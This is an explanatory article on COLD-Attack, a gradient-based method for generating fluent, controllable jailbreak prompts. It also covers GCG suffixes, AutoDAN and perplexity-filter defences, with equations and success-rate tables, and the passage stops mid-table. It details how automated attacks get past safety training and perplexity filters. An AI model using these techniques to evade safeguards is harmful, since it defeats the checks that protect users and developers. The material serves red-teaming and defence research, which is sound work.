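# COLD-Attack: fluent and controllable jailbreaks of language models by energy-based decoding

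## Safety training, adversarial suffixes and perplexity filters

COLD-Attack is a method for automatically writing jailbreaks, inputs that get a chatbot to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Xingang Guo, Fangxu Yu, Huan Zhang, Lianhui Qin and Bin Hu, of the University of Illinois at Urbana–Champaign, the University of California, San Diego and the Allen Institute for AI, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. The best-known earlier automatic method produced gibberish, which a simple filter can block. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether refusals also hold against prompts that read like ordinary language and whose wording, tone or position the tester can choose.

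A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast sample of the internet, including objectionable material. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues observed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that public chatbots do not produce obviously inappropriate content when a user asks for it directly. But they also described safety training as a repair after the fact, applied to a model that can still generate harmful text. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to produce that text despite its safety training.

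People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand. A well-known family, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, asks the model to play a character without restrictions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two weaknesses that such prompts exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and a request in an unusual form, such as a cipher or a less common language, can fall outside what the safety training covered even though the model can still interpret it.

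Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internal weights and gradients, so it needs a model that the attacker can download. A black-box attack only sends prompts and reads replies, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, but white-box jailbreaks are still useful because a prompt found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. Guo and colleagues add that white-box searches produce less predictable prompts than black-box methods, which tend to rely on recognisable templates.

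### GCG and its objective

Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks in July 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, extra text that makes the model comply.

A computer search for such a suffix needs a score to maximize. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model's reply starts with a particular affirmative opening. For a harmless request for a lasagne recipe, the opening would be "Sure, here is a recipe for lasagne". They chose this over the probability of a particular harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them might be useless for other requests. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each depending on everything before it, so a refusal becomes unlikely once the reply has begun with agreement. The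 opening repeats the request because, if the target were only the word "Sure", the search might settle on a suffix that changes the subject, for instance by asking for a joke.

In symbols, GCG looks for the suffix that minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}).$$

The probability of the reply's opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so modest gains on each token make the whole opening much more likely. For a five-token opening, raising each token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the opening's probability from about 0.03 to about 0.59.

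GCG searches by swapping tokens in the suffix. At each step it uses the model's gradients to estimate, for every position, which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. These estimates are rough because gradients describe tiny continuous changes, whereas swapping a token is a discrete change. GCG therefore runs the model on a random sample of the promising swaps to measure their true loss, keeps the best one, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

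In the original tests, the method elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes found on open models also transferred to commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suspected that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. All of these are 2023 models.

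Nothing in this objective favours readable text. It scores the probability of the reply given the suffix, but not how probable the suffix itself is as English. A sensible phrase and a jumble of punctuation therefore score the same if they make the opening of the reply equally likely. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^44 strings of ten tokens, and a vanishingly small share of them are sentences, so a search that doesn't account for readability will almost always produce an unreadable suffix.

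### Perplexity as a detector

That gives defenders something to measure. Perplexity (PPL) expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *L* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that every token had probability 1/25. Each logarithm is then about −3.22, the average is the same, and exp(3.22) gives a perplexity of 25. If every token had probability 1/5000, each logarithm is about −8.52 and the perplexity is 5,000. One can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the model was, in effect, choosing among at each step.

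A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1,000 lets the first text through and blocks the second. The filter adds little computation because a model already computes these probabilities when it processes a prompt.

Averaging over the whole prompt can, however, hide a stretch of gibberish. If 60 tokens of ordinary prose with probability 1/25 each are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with probability 1/5000 each, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 94 and passes the filter. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores a prompt in short chunks and flags it if any chunk's perplexity is too high. In the example, a chunk from inside the gibberish would still have a perplexity of 5,000.

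The filters worked extremely well against GCG. Jain and colleagues tested them on five open models, and the plain filter let through none of the GCG prompts on four and 1% on the fifth. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 GCG prompts and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every genuine attack among them was above 200.

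Perplexity filters can also block ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 of these, and some had perplexities ten times higher than those of the GCG prompts. Code, mathematics, misspellings, languages other than English and very short messages all tend to score high. In a harmless example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137 under GPT-2, and "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of about 1,045. A threshold of 1,000 would block only the misspelled sentence, while a threshold of 100 would block both.

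Jain and colleagues found that the plain filter flagged about 6% of a standard set of benign instructions on average and the windowed filter about 9%, which they considered untenable if flagging meant refusing to answer. They thought the filter more useful as a trigger for further checks. Alon and Kamfonas reduced the false alarms by training a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length, because GCG prompts are long and most ordinary prompts with high perplexity are short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in their test set.

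The perplexity filter caught none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks. No choice of threshold can fix this limitation, because perplexity measures how unusual a text is, not how harmful. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful instructions, so plainly worded harmful requests pass by design and safety training has to deal with them. The two defences complement each other as long as any prompt that defeats safety training also has high perplexity. Hand-written jailbreaks already broke that condition, but people had to invent them one by one, and a provider could blacklist those that circulated online. Readable jailbreaks generated automatically would be harder to contain.

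The same limit appears in later work on newer systems. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related threat, instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user. In its tests, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that generates unreadable tokens but poorly against one that generates readable text.

### The first readable attacks

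An attacker could try to get past a perplexity filter by adding readability to GCG's objective, and Jain and colleagues tested this against their own filter. They combined a loss for the affirmative opening with a loss for the perplexity of the text, and varied the weight between them. GCG could not optimize both. As the weight on perplexity rose, the success rate soon fell below that of the harmful requests with no suffix. At the highest perplexity weight at which the attack still worked, almost all prompts passed the plain filter but only 20% passed the windowed one.

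Jain and colleagues attributed this result to the weakness of existing search methods for text, rather than concluding that text must be strange to break safety training. They left open whether a better method would succeed. Within about a month, two groups had found better methods. Both named their method AutoDAN, after the hand-written DAN prompts, and later papers tell them apart by first author.

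Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced AutoDAN-Zhu in *AutoDAN*. They argue that GCG's editing method makes its suffixes hard to read. A swap early in a sentence can change the meaning of everything after it, so a fixed-length string rarely becomes good prose. AutoDAN-Zhu instead writes the suffix from left to right, as a language model does. For each new token it adds two scores, an attack score for how much the token raises the probability of the affirmative opening and a naturalness score for how well the token fits as the next word. The attack score has more influence when many words have similar naturalness scores. It decides among dozens of words after "she walked into the", but can hardly change the choice after "once upon a", where only "time" is natural.

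To test it, Zhu and colleagues built a perplexity filter and set its threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. The results below are for Vicuna-7B on harmful requests not used in the search.

| Method | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
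| AutoDAN-Zhu | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The success rates are somewhat generous. They count any reply that does not open with a listed refusal phrase, and when Zhu and colleagues labelled 600 replies by hand they found that this overstated success on Vicuna-7B by 10%. The effect of the filter is far larger than that. The median perplexity of the real user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes were *more* predictable than what people normally type, and pushing its success rate below 60% would have meant flagging over 90% of ordinary prompts. (Perplexities are only comparable when the same model does the scoring, a drawback that *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out. Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, so their 884 and the GPT-2 figures above are on different scales.)

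AutoDAN-Liu, introduced in *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), starts from a jailbreak written by a person. A language model rewords it into a population of variants, which a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection, then evolves. Each variant's fitness is the probability of the affirmative opening, the same quantity that GCG uses. The algorithm keeps the fittest variants unchanged. It alters others by swapping sentences between them, replacing words with near-synonyms that have appeared in successful variants, or having the language model reword them again. The text stays readable because the original was readable and every operation works on whole words or sentences. The method depends on the human original, which also limits how varied the results can be.

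### The gap that COLD-Attack addresses

By the end of 2023, automatic jailbreaks could be fluent, but Guo and colleagues argued that fluency was too narrow a goal for two reasons. First, a defender can remove even a fluent suffix by cutting off the end of the prompt without reading it. An attacker might hide the attack better by rewording the whole request or placing the adversarial text between two other sentences. Second, a developer who tests a model against a single style of attack learns little about the others. Refusals that hold against a neutral sentence may not hold against a cheerful or anxious one. A thorough test needs a way to set such features deliberately, which Guo and colleagues call controllability.

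COLD-Attack compares earlier white-box methods and finds that none offers this kind of control over the attack text. It attributes AutoDAN-Zhu's limits to generating text word by word. A requirement such as "keep the meaning of the original request" applies to the whole text and is hard to enforce on an unfinished sentence. For AutoDAN-Liu, it reports no clear way to impose requirements at all.

This criticism is a little harsh on AutoDAN-Zhu. Zhu and colleagues had described a variant, Semi-AutoDAN, that gives some influence over content and style. Translating the target opening into French changes the resulting prompts, and starting the adversarial text with a hand-written line that gives the model a character's name produces prompts that address that character. AutoDAN-Zhu can also put its text before the request instead of after it. But these methods give only loose control, and the tester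 sees their effect only after generating the prompts. Neither AutoDAN lets a tester state several requirements at the outset and search for a text that meets them all.

Researchers in controllable text generation had worked for years on producing fluent text that meets set requirements. Guo and colleagues noticed that a fluent jailbreak adds only one requirement, that the text also succeed as an attack. They therefore took an existing method from that field, which expresses each requirement as an energy function (a score that is lower the better a text meets the requirement), and added GCG's objective as another energy function.

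## How COLD-Attack writes a prompt

Guo and colleagues adapted COLD (Constrained Decoding with Langevin Dynamics), which Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) developed in *COLD Decoding* for harmless writing tasks, such as filling the gap in "The ___ has eight legs". A language model that writes from left to right has to choose the missing word based only on "The", when "dog" is at least as good a choice as "spider", because the words that rule out "dog" come later.

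In one of their experiments, the model received the first and last lines of a story and had to write the line between them. Given "Arnold was scared of cats" and "Arnold dumped his girlfriend", GPT-2 writing from left to right produced "He was afraid of the dark." COLD, using the same model, produced "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover." COLD's line is missing an article, but the story makes sense with it. Across 200 such stories, human raters scored COLD's lines higher than the left-to-right lines for coherence with the ending (3.06 against 2.68 out of 5) and slightly lower for grammar (4.44 against 4.57).

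COLD generates text from an existing model, so it needs no training. It does need the model's gradients, which makes COLD-Attack a white-box attack.

### Soft words

COLD starts from a draft and improves it, using gradients to decide what to change. A gradient measures how a score responds to a tiny change in its input, but words can't change by tiny amounts, since nothing lies a hundredth of the way from "spider" to "table". The gradient of a score with respect to a word is therefore undefined.

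COLD avoids this problem by replacing each token with a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of "spider", "table" and "dog", logits of 2, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Raising the 2 to 2.1 moves "spider" to about 0.80. Gradients exist because small changes to the logits have small effects. But there are many more numbers to adjust, since ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 become 300,000 logits.

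Qin and colleagues call this a soft sequence. A language model can process one because it represents every token as a vector, or embedding. For a soft token, COLD feeds in the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the token's probabilities. If "spider" and "dog" each have a probability of one half, the model receives the midpoint of their two embeddings, which is not the embedding of any real word.

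### What the energy rewards

COLD-Attack scores a soft sequence ỹ with a total energy,

$$E(\tilde{y}) = \sum_i \lambda_i E_i(\tilde{y}),$$

where each $E_i$ is low when the text meets one requirement and the weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much that requirement counts. Guo and colleagues define four such terms and combine them differently for different kinds of attack.

The attack term is GCG's objective, the negative log-probability that the reply begins with an affirmative opening.

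The fluency term compares the soft sequence with the model's own predictions. At each position *i*, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it, and the term measures the cross-entropy between that prediction and the soft token:

$$E_{\text{flu}}(\tilde{y}) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<i})\,\log q_i(v),$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary, *p* is the model's prediction and $q_i$ is the softmax of the logits at position *i*. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. This differs slightly from perplexity, which depends only on the probability of the word that actually appears. The fluency term asks the soft token to match the whole prediction, including its uncertainty.

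When the aim is to reword a request, a similarity term keeps the meaning close to the original. The term is the negative cosine similarity between the average token embeddings of the two texts, so it is lowest when the averages point in the same direction. This is a crude measure of meaning because an average doesn't depend on word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would count as identical.

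Finally, a lexical term computes a differentiable count of overlaps with a list of words or phrases. It can reward chosen words, such as cheerful ones to set the tone, or penalise unwanted ones if its sign is reversed. COLD-Attack uses it both ways, and penalises stock refusal phrases.

Qin and colleagues' method accepts any differentiable score as a constraint, so more terms are easy to add. But the terms conflict, so someone has to choose weights that balance them. When Qin and colleagues removed any one of three constraints from the story task, the grammar rating rose from 4.17 to between 4.35 and 4.61, while overall coherence fell.

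### Downhill, with noise

Langevin dynamics then lowers the energy by repeating one update:

$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta \nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \epsilon.$$

The gradient ∇E points in the direction where the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the logits toward lower energy. The step size η sets how far they move, and ε is random noise. Each step updates the logits at every position at once, so a requirement about the end of a sentence can change its beginning.

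Without the noise, this would be ordinary gradient descent, which can get stuck in a local minimum, a solution better than its neighbours but worse than others further away. The noise lets the process explore more widely instead of collapsing into a single minimum (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). COLD and COLD-Attack both start with a lot of noise and gradually reduce it, so that early steps explore and later ones refine. Because of the noise, separate runs can also produce different prompts, which is useful to a tester who wants variety.

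There is a more formal reason for the noise too. An energy function defines a probability distribution over texts,

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{-E(y)}}{Z},$$

in which low-energy texts are the most likely. *Z* is the sum of $e^{-E}$ over every possible text, which makes the probabilities add up to one and is far too large to compute. Langevin dynamics doesn't need it, because *Z* is the same for every text and drops out of the gradient. With the right noise and step sizes, and enough steps, the procedure draws soft sequences from this distribution rather than converging on a single best one. Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so they only approximate this.

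The same update can serve purposes other than attacks. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, applied it to a model's replies to make them safer, replacing the attack term with the score of a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. They report a relative improvement of up to 78% over the next-best method they tested on AdvBench's harmful requests.

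### One step by hand

A small example fills the gap in "The ___ has eight legs" from a vocabulary of three words. After "The", the model gives "spider" a probability of 0.2, "table" 0.3 and "dog" 0.5. The energy has two equally weighted terms: the fluency term, and −log q(spider), which is low when the soft token gives "spider" a high probability. Instead of the second term, COLD itself would use one for how well "has eight legs" follows the gap. All logits start at zero, the step size is 1 and there is no noise.

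For both terms, the gradient at each logit is the current probability minus the term's target probability. The targets are the model's own 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the fluency term, and 1, 0 and 0 for the spider term.

| | spider | table | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient of fluency term | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Gradient of spider term | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
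| Total gradient | −0.53 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| New logit | 0.53 | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| New probability | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The total energy falls from about 2.20 to 1.91. All of the improvement comes from the spider term, which falls from 1.10 to 0.64. The fluency term gets worse, rising from 1.10 to 1.26.

With further steps, the probabilities would settle at 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25, halfway between the best values for each term alone. The soft token never becomes a definite "spider", however long the procedure runs, because the fluency term penalises it for being more concentrated than the model's distribution.

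### Guided decoding

Finally, COLD turns the soft sequence into text. Qin and colleagues found that taking the token with the highest logit at each position can produce text that reads badly, even with a fluency term in the energy, because other terms conflict with it. They therefore use the language model as a "guardian". Working from left to right, COLD finds the *k* tokens that are most likely under the model given the text so far, then picks the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence.

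In the example, *k* = 3 makes all three words eligible, and the decoder picks "spider", which has the highest logit. With *k* = 2, the model's shortlist is "dog" and "table". "Dog" has the higher logit, so the output is "The dog has eight legs". The shortlist has overridden the constraint, even though the soft token put more than half of its probability on "spider".

The size of the shortlist is thus a second control on the balance between fluency and the other constraints. As Qin and colleagues widened it from 2 tokens to 100 in the story task, the grammar rating fell steadily from 4.38 to 3.80. Coherence with the ending rose from 2.88 to 3.09 at ten tokens and then fell slightly, probably because clumsy sentences are also harder to follow. For some tasks they also added the required words to the shortlist, which in the example would allow "spider" at *k* = 2.

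COLD-Attack uses this procedure but draws the shortlist only from the model's top *k* tokens. Guo and colleagues report that the prompts are typically not fluent without this procedure.

### From soft prompt to hard prompt

The conversion is also the weakest step in the method. The search measures the energy of a soft prompt, but a chatbot's user can only type a hard one, made of real words, and the energy may rise when the soft prompt is converted. The guard may exclude the word that the logits favour. Even when it doesn't, the model has been responding to a blend of words, and it may respond differently to the single word chosen. Because each shortlist depends on the words already chosen, one substitution early in the prompt can also change which words are eligible later.

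A soft prompt and the real words nearest to it don't necessarily do the same thing, as an experiment from before COLD showed. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, who included all four of COLD's developers, trained soft prompts to make GPT-2 perform a task, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, while pushing each prompt towards an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. Converting the soft prompts to their nearest words recovered the unrelated text almost exactly, with an overlap of at least 94% on four of the five tasks. Yet the soft prompts performed their own tasks nearly as well as unrestricted ones, with a relative loss of accuracy of about 2% or less on average. Khashabi and colleagues searched for such mismatches deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often they arise by accident.

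COLD's theoretical guarantee doesn't hold after the conversion either. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, built a toy language model with a two-word vocabulary, small enough to calculate the correct probability of every text. COLD's outputs followed a very different distribution, and running it for longer would not help, because it samples from a continuous space rather than from actual words. This matters less for jailbreaking, because a tester only needs some prompts that work, which needn't be a statistically faithful sample.

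The evidence on the quality of COLD's text in harmless tasks is mixed. In its developers' own test of writing sentences with required keywords, COLD included 94.5% of the words, against 91.0% for a specialised method, but its text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 55 against 29. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2025) reports weaker results. In its keyword test, COLD always included the keyword but wrote poor sentences, with an average perplexity of 242 against 23 for the paper's own method. In its test of positive sentiment, COLD's text was fluent, with a perplexity of 16, but one outside classifier gave it an average probability of only 0.52 of being positive, against 0.89 for the paper's method.

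Pynadath and Zhang blame the continuous space, where small steps rarely change a word. That can't be the whole explanation, because BOLT, another method in their comparison, also searches a continuous space and reached a perplexity of 32 on the keyword task. BOLT uses its continuous variables to steer the model as it writes from left to right, so it never has to convert a finished soft sequence into words. This suggests that the conversion causes much of the loss of fluency.

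### How this differs from GCG

GCG computes its loss on real text at every step, though its gradients are only a rough guide to which tokens to swap. COLD-Attack computes exact gradients for a softened version of the problem and produces real text only once, at the end. It therefore doesn't have to test many candidates at every step, and it can change all the words together.

Guo and colleagues also tested two earlier attacks that searched in continuous space. PEZ adjusts embeddings and then replaces each with the nearest real token, while GBDA adjusts probabilities over tokens. On Vicuna, GPT-4 judged PEZ successful on 6% of requests and GBDA on 8%, compared with 30% for the same requests with nothing added. Both attacks also produced gibberish. COLD-Attack differs from both in its energy terms as well as its decoding, so the comparison can't show how much the guided decoding contributes.

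To guard against bad conversions, COLD-Attack also generates several prompts for each request, collects the model's replies to the converted text, and has GPT-4 select the reply that most clearly complies. The attack can therefore succeed even if only one of the soft prompts still works after conversion.

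## Fluency and control compared with GCG

Guo and colleagues tested COLD-Attack on 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to cover many kinds of harm with few near-duplicates. The targets were Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Llama-2, four open chat models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. In the main tests, the researchers left out the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message.

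The models differ in how often they refuse requests without an attack. When Guo and colleagues sent the requests with nothing added, GPT-4 judged that Vicuna complied with 30% of them and Guanaco with 26%, against 4% for both Mistral and Llama-2. An attack on Vicuna could therefore appear to succeed on almost a third of the requests without having any effect. Llama-2, which had explicit safety training, is a more informative test.

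### Two ways of counting success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests whose reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". This check takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it can count unhelpful replies as successes. For example, a model asked for a lasagne recipe might write only "Lasagne is a baked pasta dish from Italy", which counts as a success. So does a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases. The check can also count a helpful reply as a refusal, as when a model gives the full recipe but adds "I cannot promise that it will taste good".

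Zou and colleagues had used a stricter criterion for GCG, which required the model to make a reasonable attempt at the task. Deciding whether it had done so could take human judgement. Guo and colleagues automated that judgement with a second measure, ASR-G. GPT-4 reads the request and the reply, and scores the reply 1 if it promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions and 0 if it declines or redirects. They report that ASR-G agrees better with human annotators than ASR does, but give no figures.

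The two measures can differ widely. On Mistral, GCG had an ASR of 100% but an ASR-G of 42%, so 29 of the 50 replies passed the phrase check without GPT-4 considering them harmful. The 100% is almost automatic because Guo and colleagues ran a version of GCG that stops searching once the reply contains no listed phrase, which is the same test used to calculate ASR.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar gaps. It also used 50 AdvBench requests, and compared a phrase check with an AI judge that rates how specific and convincing a reply is. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 90% by the phrase check and 34% by the judge. On Llama-2, the rates were 34% and 18%. The widest gap, 96% and 2.7%, came from an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to that attack and found that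 31 were only translations of the request back into English.

ASR-G has errors of its own. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. Judges that give one overall verdict, as ASR-G does, generally agreed with the human labels less than judges that split the question into parts. On 330 replies that were not outright refusals, about 35% of the jailbreaks that one single-verdict judge counted as successful were failures according to the human labels. Mu didn't test GPT-4 with Guo and colleagues' instructions, so ASR-G's error rate may be different. But an ASR-G of 90% doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of the answers are usable.

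The sample is also so small that each request changes the success rate by two percentage points. A success rate of about two thirds has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±13 points.

### A fluent continuation

COLD-Attack is most directly comparable to GCG when it adds text after the request. In a harmless example, "Write a recipe for lasagne" might continue "It's for a family dinner on Sunday." In this setting, the energy combines the attack term, the fluency term and a lexical term that penalises refusal phrases. The fluency term covers the request and the continuation together, so the added text has to follow on from the request.

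The table gives ASR and ASR-G in per cent, and perplexity (PPL) measured by Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN-Zhu is the earlier method that writes a readable suffix from left to right.

| | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone, ASR / ASR-G | 48 / 30 | 44 / 26 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| GCG, ASR / ASR-G | 100 / 92 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 42 | 90 / 68 |
| GCG, PPL | 822 | 407 | 814 | 5,740 |
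| GCG with perplexity penalty, ASR / ASR-G | 100 / 70 | 100 / 68 | 100 / 32 | 82 / 28 |
| GCG with perplexity penalty, PPL | 78 | 51 | 123 | 1,142 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu, ASR / ASR-G | 90 / 84 | 100 / 80 | 92 / 84 | 92 / 68 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu, PPL | 33.43 | 50.47 | 79.53 | 152.32 |
| COLD-Attack, ASR / ASR-G | 100 / 86 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 90 | 92 / 66 |
| COLD-Attack, PPL | 32.96 | 30.55 | 26.24 | 24.83 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, COLD-Attack succeeded on 33 of 50 requests against Llama-2 and GCG on 34, a negligible difference. The perplexity was 24.83 for COLD-Attack's prompts and 5,740 for GCG's. The highest perplexity among AdvBench's requests is a little over 100, so a perplexity filter set just high enough to pass them all would block a typical GCG prompt but not a typical COLD-Attack one.

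The success rates are also level on Guanaco and close on Vicuna, where GCG succeeds on three more requests. But on Mistral, COLD-Attack has 45 successes and GCG has 21, a gap too large to be chance. AutoDAN-Zhu also reached 84% on Mistral, so GCG's low score there is probably due more to its early stopping than to any special strength of COLD-Attack, whose clear advantage over GCG is fluency.

Even COLD-Attack's gain in fluency over AutoDAN-Zhu depends on the model. Its perplexity is the same as AutoDAN-Zhu's on Vicuna, about a third as high on Mistral, and about a sixth as high on Llama-2. AutoDAN-Liu, which evolves a jailbreak written by a person, did better than both methods on Vicuna and Guanaco, with perplexities of about 15 and ASR-G of 92% and 94%, respectively. Guo and colleagues leave it out of the ranking because COLD-Attack doesn't need a human-written jailbreak to start from.

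Adding a perplexity penalty to GCG cut its perplexity by a factor of five to ten, but the prompts for Llama-2 were still far from fluent, and ASR-G on that model fell from 68% to 28%. This fits what Jain and colleagues had found in 2023. A hard limit on perplexity seems to reduce GCG's success rate less than a penalty does. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* restricted GCG to swaps that kept the prompt under a perplexity threshold, and GCG's average success rate over ten models fell from 28% to 24%. However, that threshold was lenient enough to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, and it used a simpler perplexity based on how rare each pair of neighbouring tokens is. GCG can evidently avoid the rarest pairs, which is easier than writing a fluent sentence.

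COLD-Attack also trades attack success for fluency. Guo and colleagues varied the weight of the fluency term on Llama-2 over a thousandfold range, and ASR fell noticeably as the weight rose. This is expected because the energy is a weighted sum, so a larger fluency weight reduces the attack term's relative influence on the search. The results in the table come from one point on that trade-off, and weighting fluency more heavily would have lowered the success rates.

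Guo and colleagues also ran COLD-Attack on all 520 AdvBench requests. ASR-G was 92.88% on Vicuna, 90.76% on Guanaco, 89.62% on Mistral and 67.11% on Llama-2, with perplexities between 28 and 37 on the first three and 26.54 on Llama-2. The larger sample makes COLD-Attack's rates more certain, but this run did not include the other attacks. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) cited the 67.11% as the best result they knew of from a competing fluent white-box attack.

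Thompson and Sklar also give a reason for caution about the perplexity figures. When they penalised perplexity under a single model, their search found prompts with low perplexity under that model that looked like nonsense to people, sometimes because the same token appeared dozens of times. One such prompt had a perplexity of only 17.6. This is less of a problem for COLD-Attack on Mistral and Llama-2, because perplexity was measured with a different model from the one that guided the search. As another check, Guo and colleagues used BERT, an older language model trained partly to recognise whether one sentence follows another. BERT classified between 88% and 98% of the continuations as following the text before them. This is decent evidence of coherence, but it does not replace evaluation by human readers.

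### Rewording the request

COLD-Attack's paraphrasing mode rewrites the request itself. For example, "Write a recipe for lasagne" might become "Give me the steps for making a lasagne". The energy combines the attack, fluency and similarity terms.

COLD-Attack's ASR-G was 80% on Vicuna, 78% on Guanaco, 90% on Mistral and 74% on Llama-2. Guo and colleagues compared this with ordinary paraphrases from GPT-4 and two established tools, PRISM and PAWS, which scored between 2% and 36%, about the same as the original requests. Rewording a request was therefore not enough to get past these models' refusals, and the wording had to come from a search against the model.

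The rewordings stayed fairly close to the originals. Their BERTScore, which compares two texts by the meanings of their words in context and gives 1 for identical texts, was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4's paraphrases. COLD-Attack also kept more of the original words than GPT-4 did. A rewording could still ask for something different, since "Write a recipe for lasagne" and "Write a review of lasagne" share most of their words. If the search sometimes softened a request, some of the successes would be less serious than they look.

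Adding the lexical term with a list of words such as "joyful" or "anxious" gives control over sentiment. The table shows ASR-G and then the share of prompts that met the sentiment requirement, both as percentages.

| | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentiment required | 80 | 78 | 90 | 74 |
| Positive | 64 / 100 | 56 / 70 | 60 / 94 | 58 / 96 |
| Negative | 64 / 100 | 80 / 96 | 90 / 100 | 40 / 76 |

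Changing the sentiment from positive to negative raised ASR-G by 30 points on Mistral and 24 on Guanaco, lowered it by 18 on Llama-2 and made no difference on Vicuna. Guo and colleagues conclude that the effect of emotional language on safety depends on the model, so a developer who tests only one tone could miss a weakness.

The practical advice is sound, since emotional wording hardly ever helped the attack compared with a plain rewording. At best, negative wording gained a single request on Guanaco. Emotional wording mostly made the attack less successful, and one sentiment did so more than the other. The explanation is less certain, because on Guanaco and Llama-2 the less successful sentiment was also harder for the search to produce. Part of the difference may therefore come from how hard it is to fit certain words into a prompt for a given model, rather than from how the model reacts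 to their tone.

Another result does suggest that sentiment has a real effect on Llama-2. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues specified the sentiment in an instruction about the reply instead of in the attack text. ASR was 64% when they asked for a sad reply, compared with 80% for an exciting one.

Controlling sentiment through keywords is also rather imprecise, because a sentence can contain "anxious" without sounding anxious. In one published example for Mistral, the search produced a prompt with negative words scattered through it that barely makes sense as English.

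### Text in the middle

The third kind of attack places the adversarial text between the request and a further instruction. A harmless example is "Write a recipe for lasagne", then the inserted text, then "Write the output as a Twitter post." The energy has the same three terms as for a continuation, but the attack and fluency terms cover the whole prompt, including the final instruction. The inserted text must follow from the text before it and lead into the text after it. COLD-Attack is better suited to this than AutoDAN-Zhu, because AutoDAN-Zhu's fluency score depends only on the text already written.

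Guo and colleagues used four kinds of final instruction. The table shows results on Llama-2 as percentages, first ASR-G and then the share of replies that followed the instruction.

| Instruction about | Nothing inserted | GCG | AutoDAN-Zhu | COLD-Attack |
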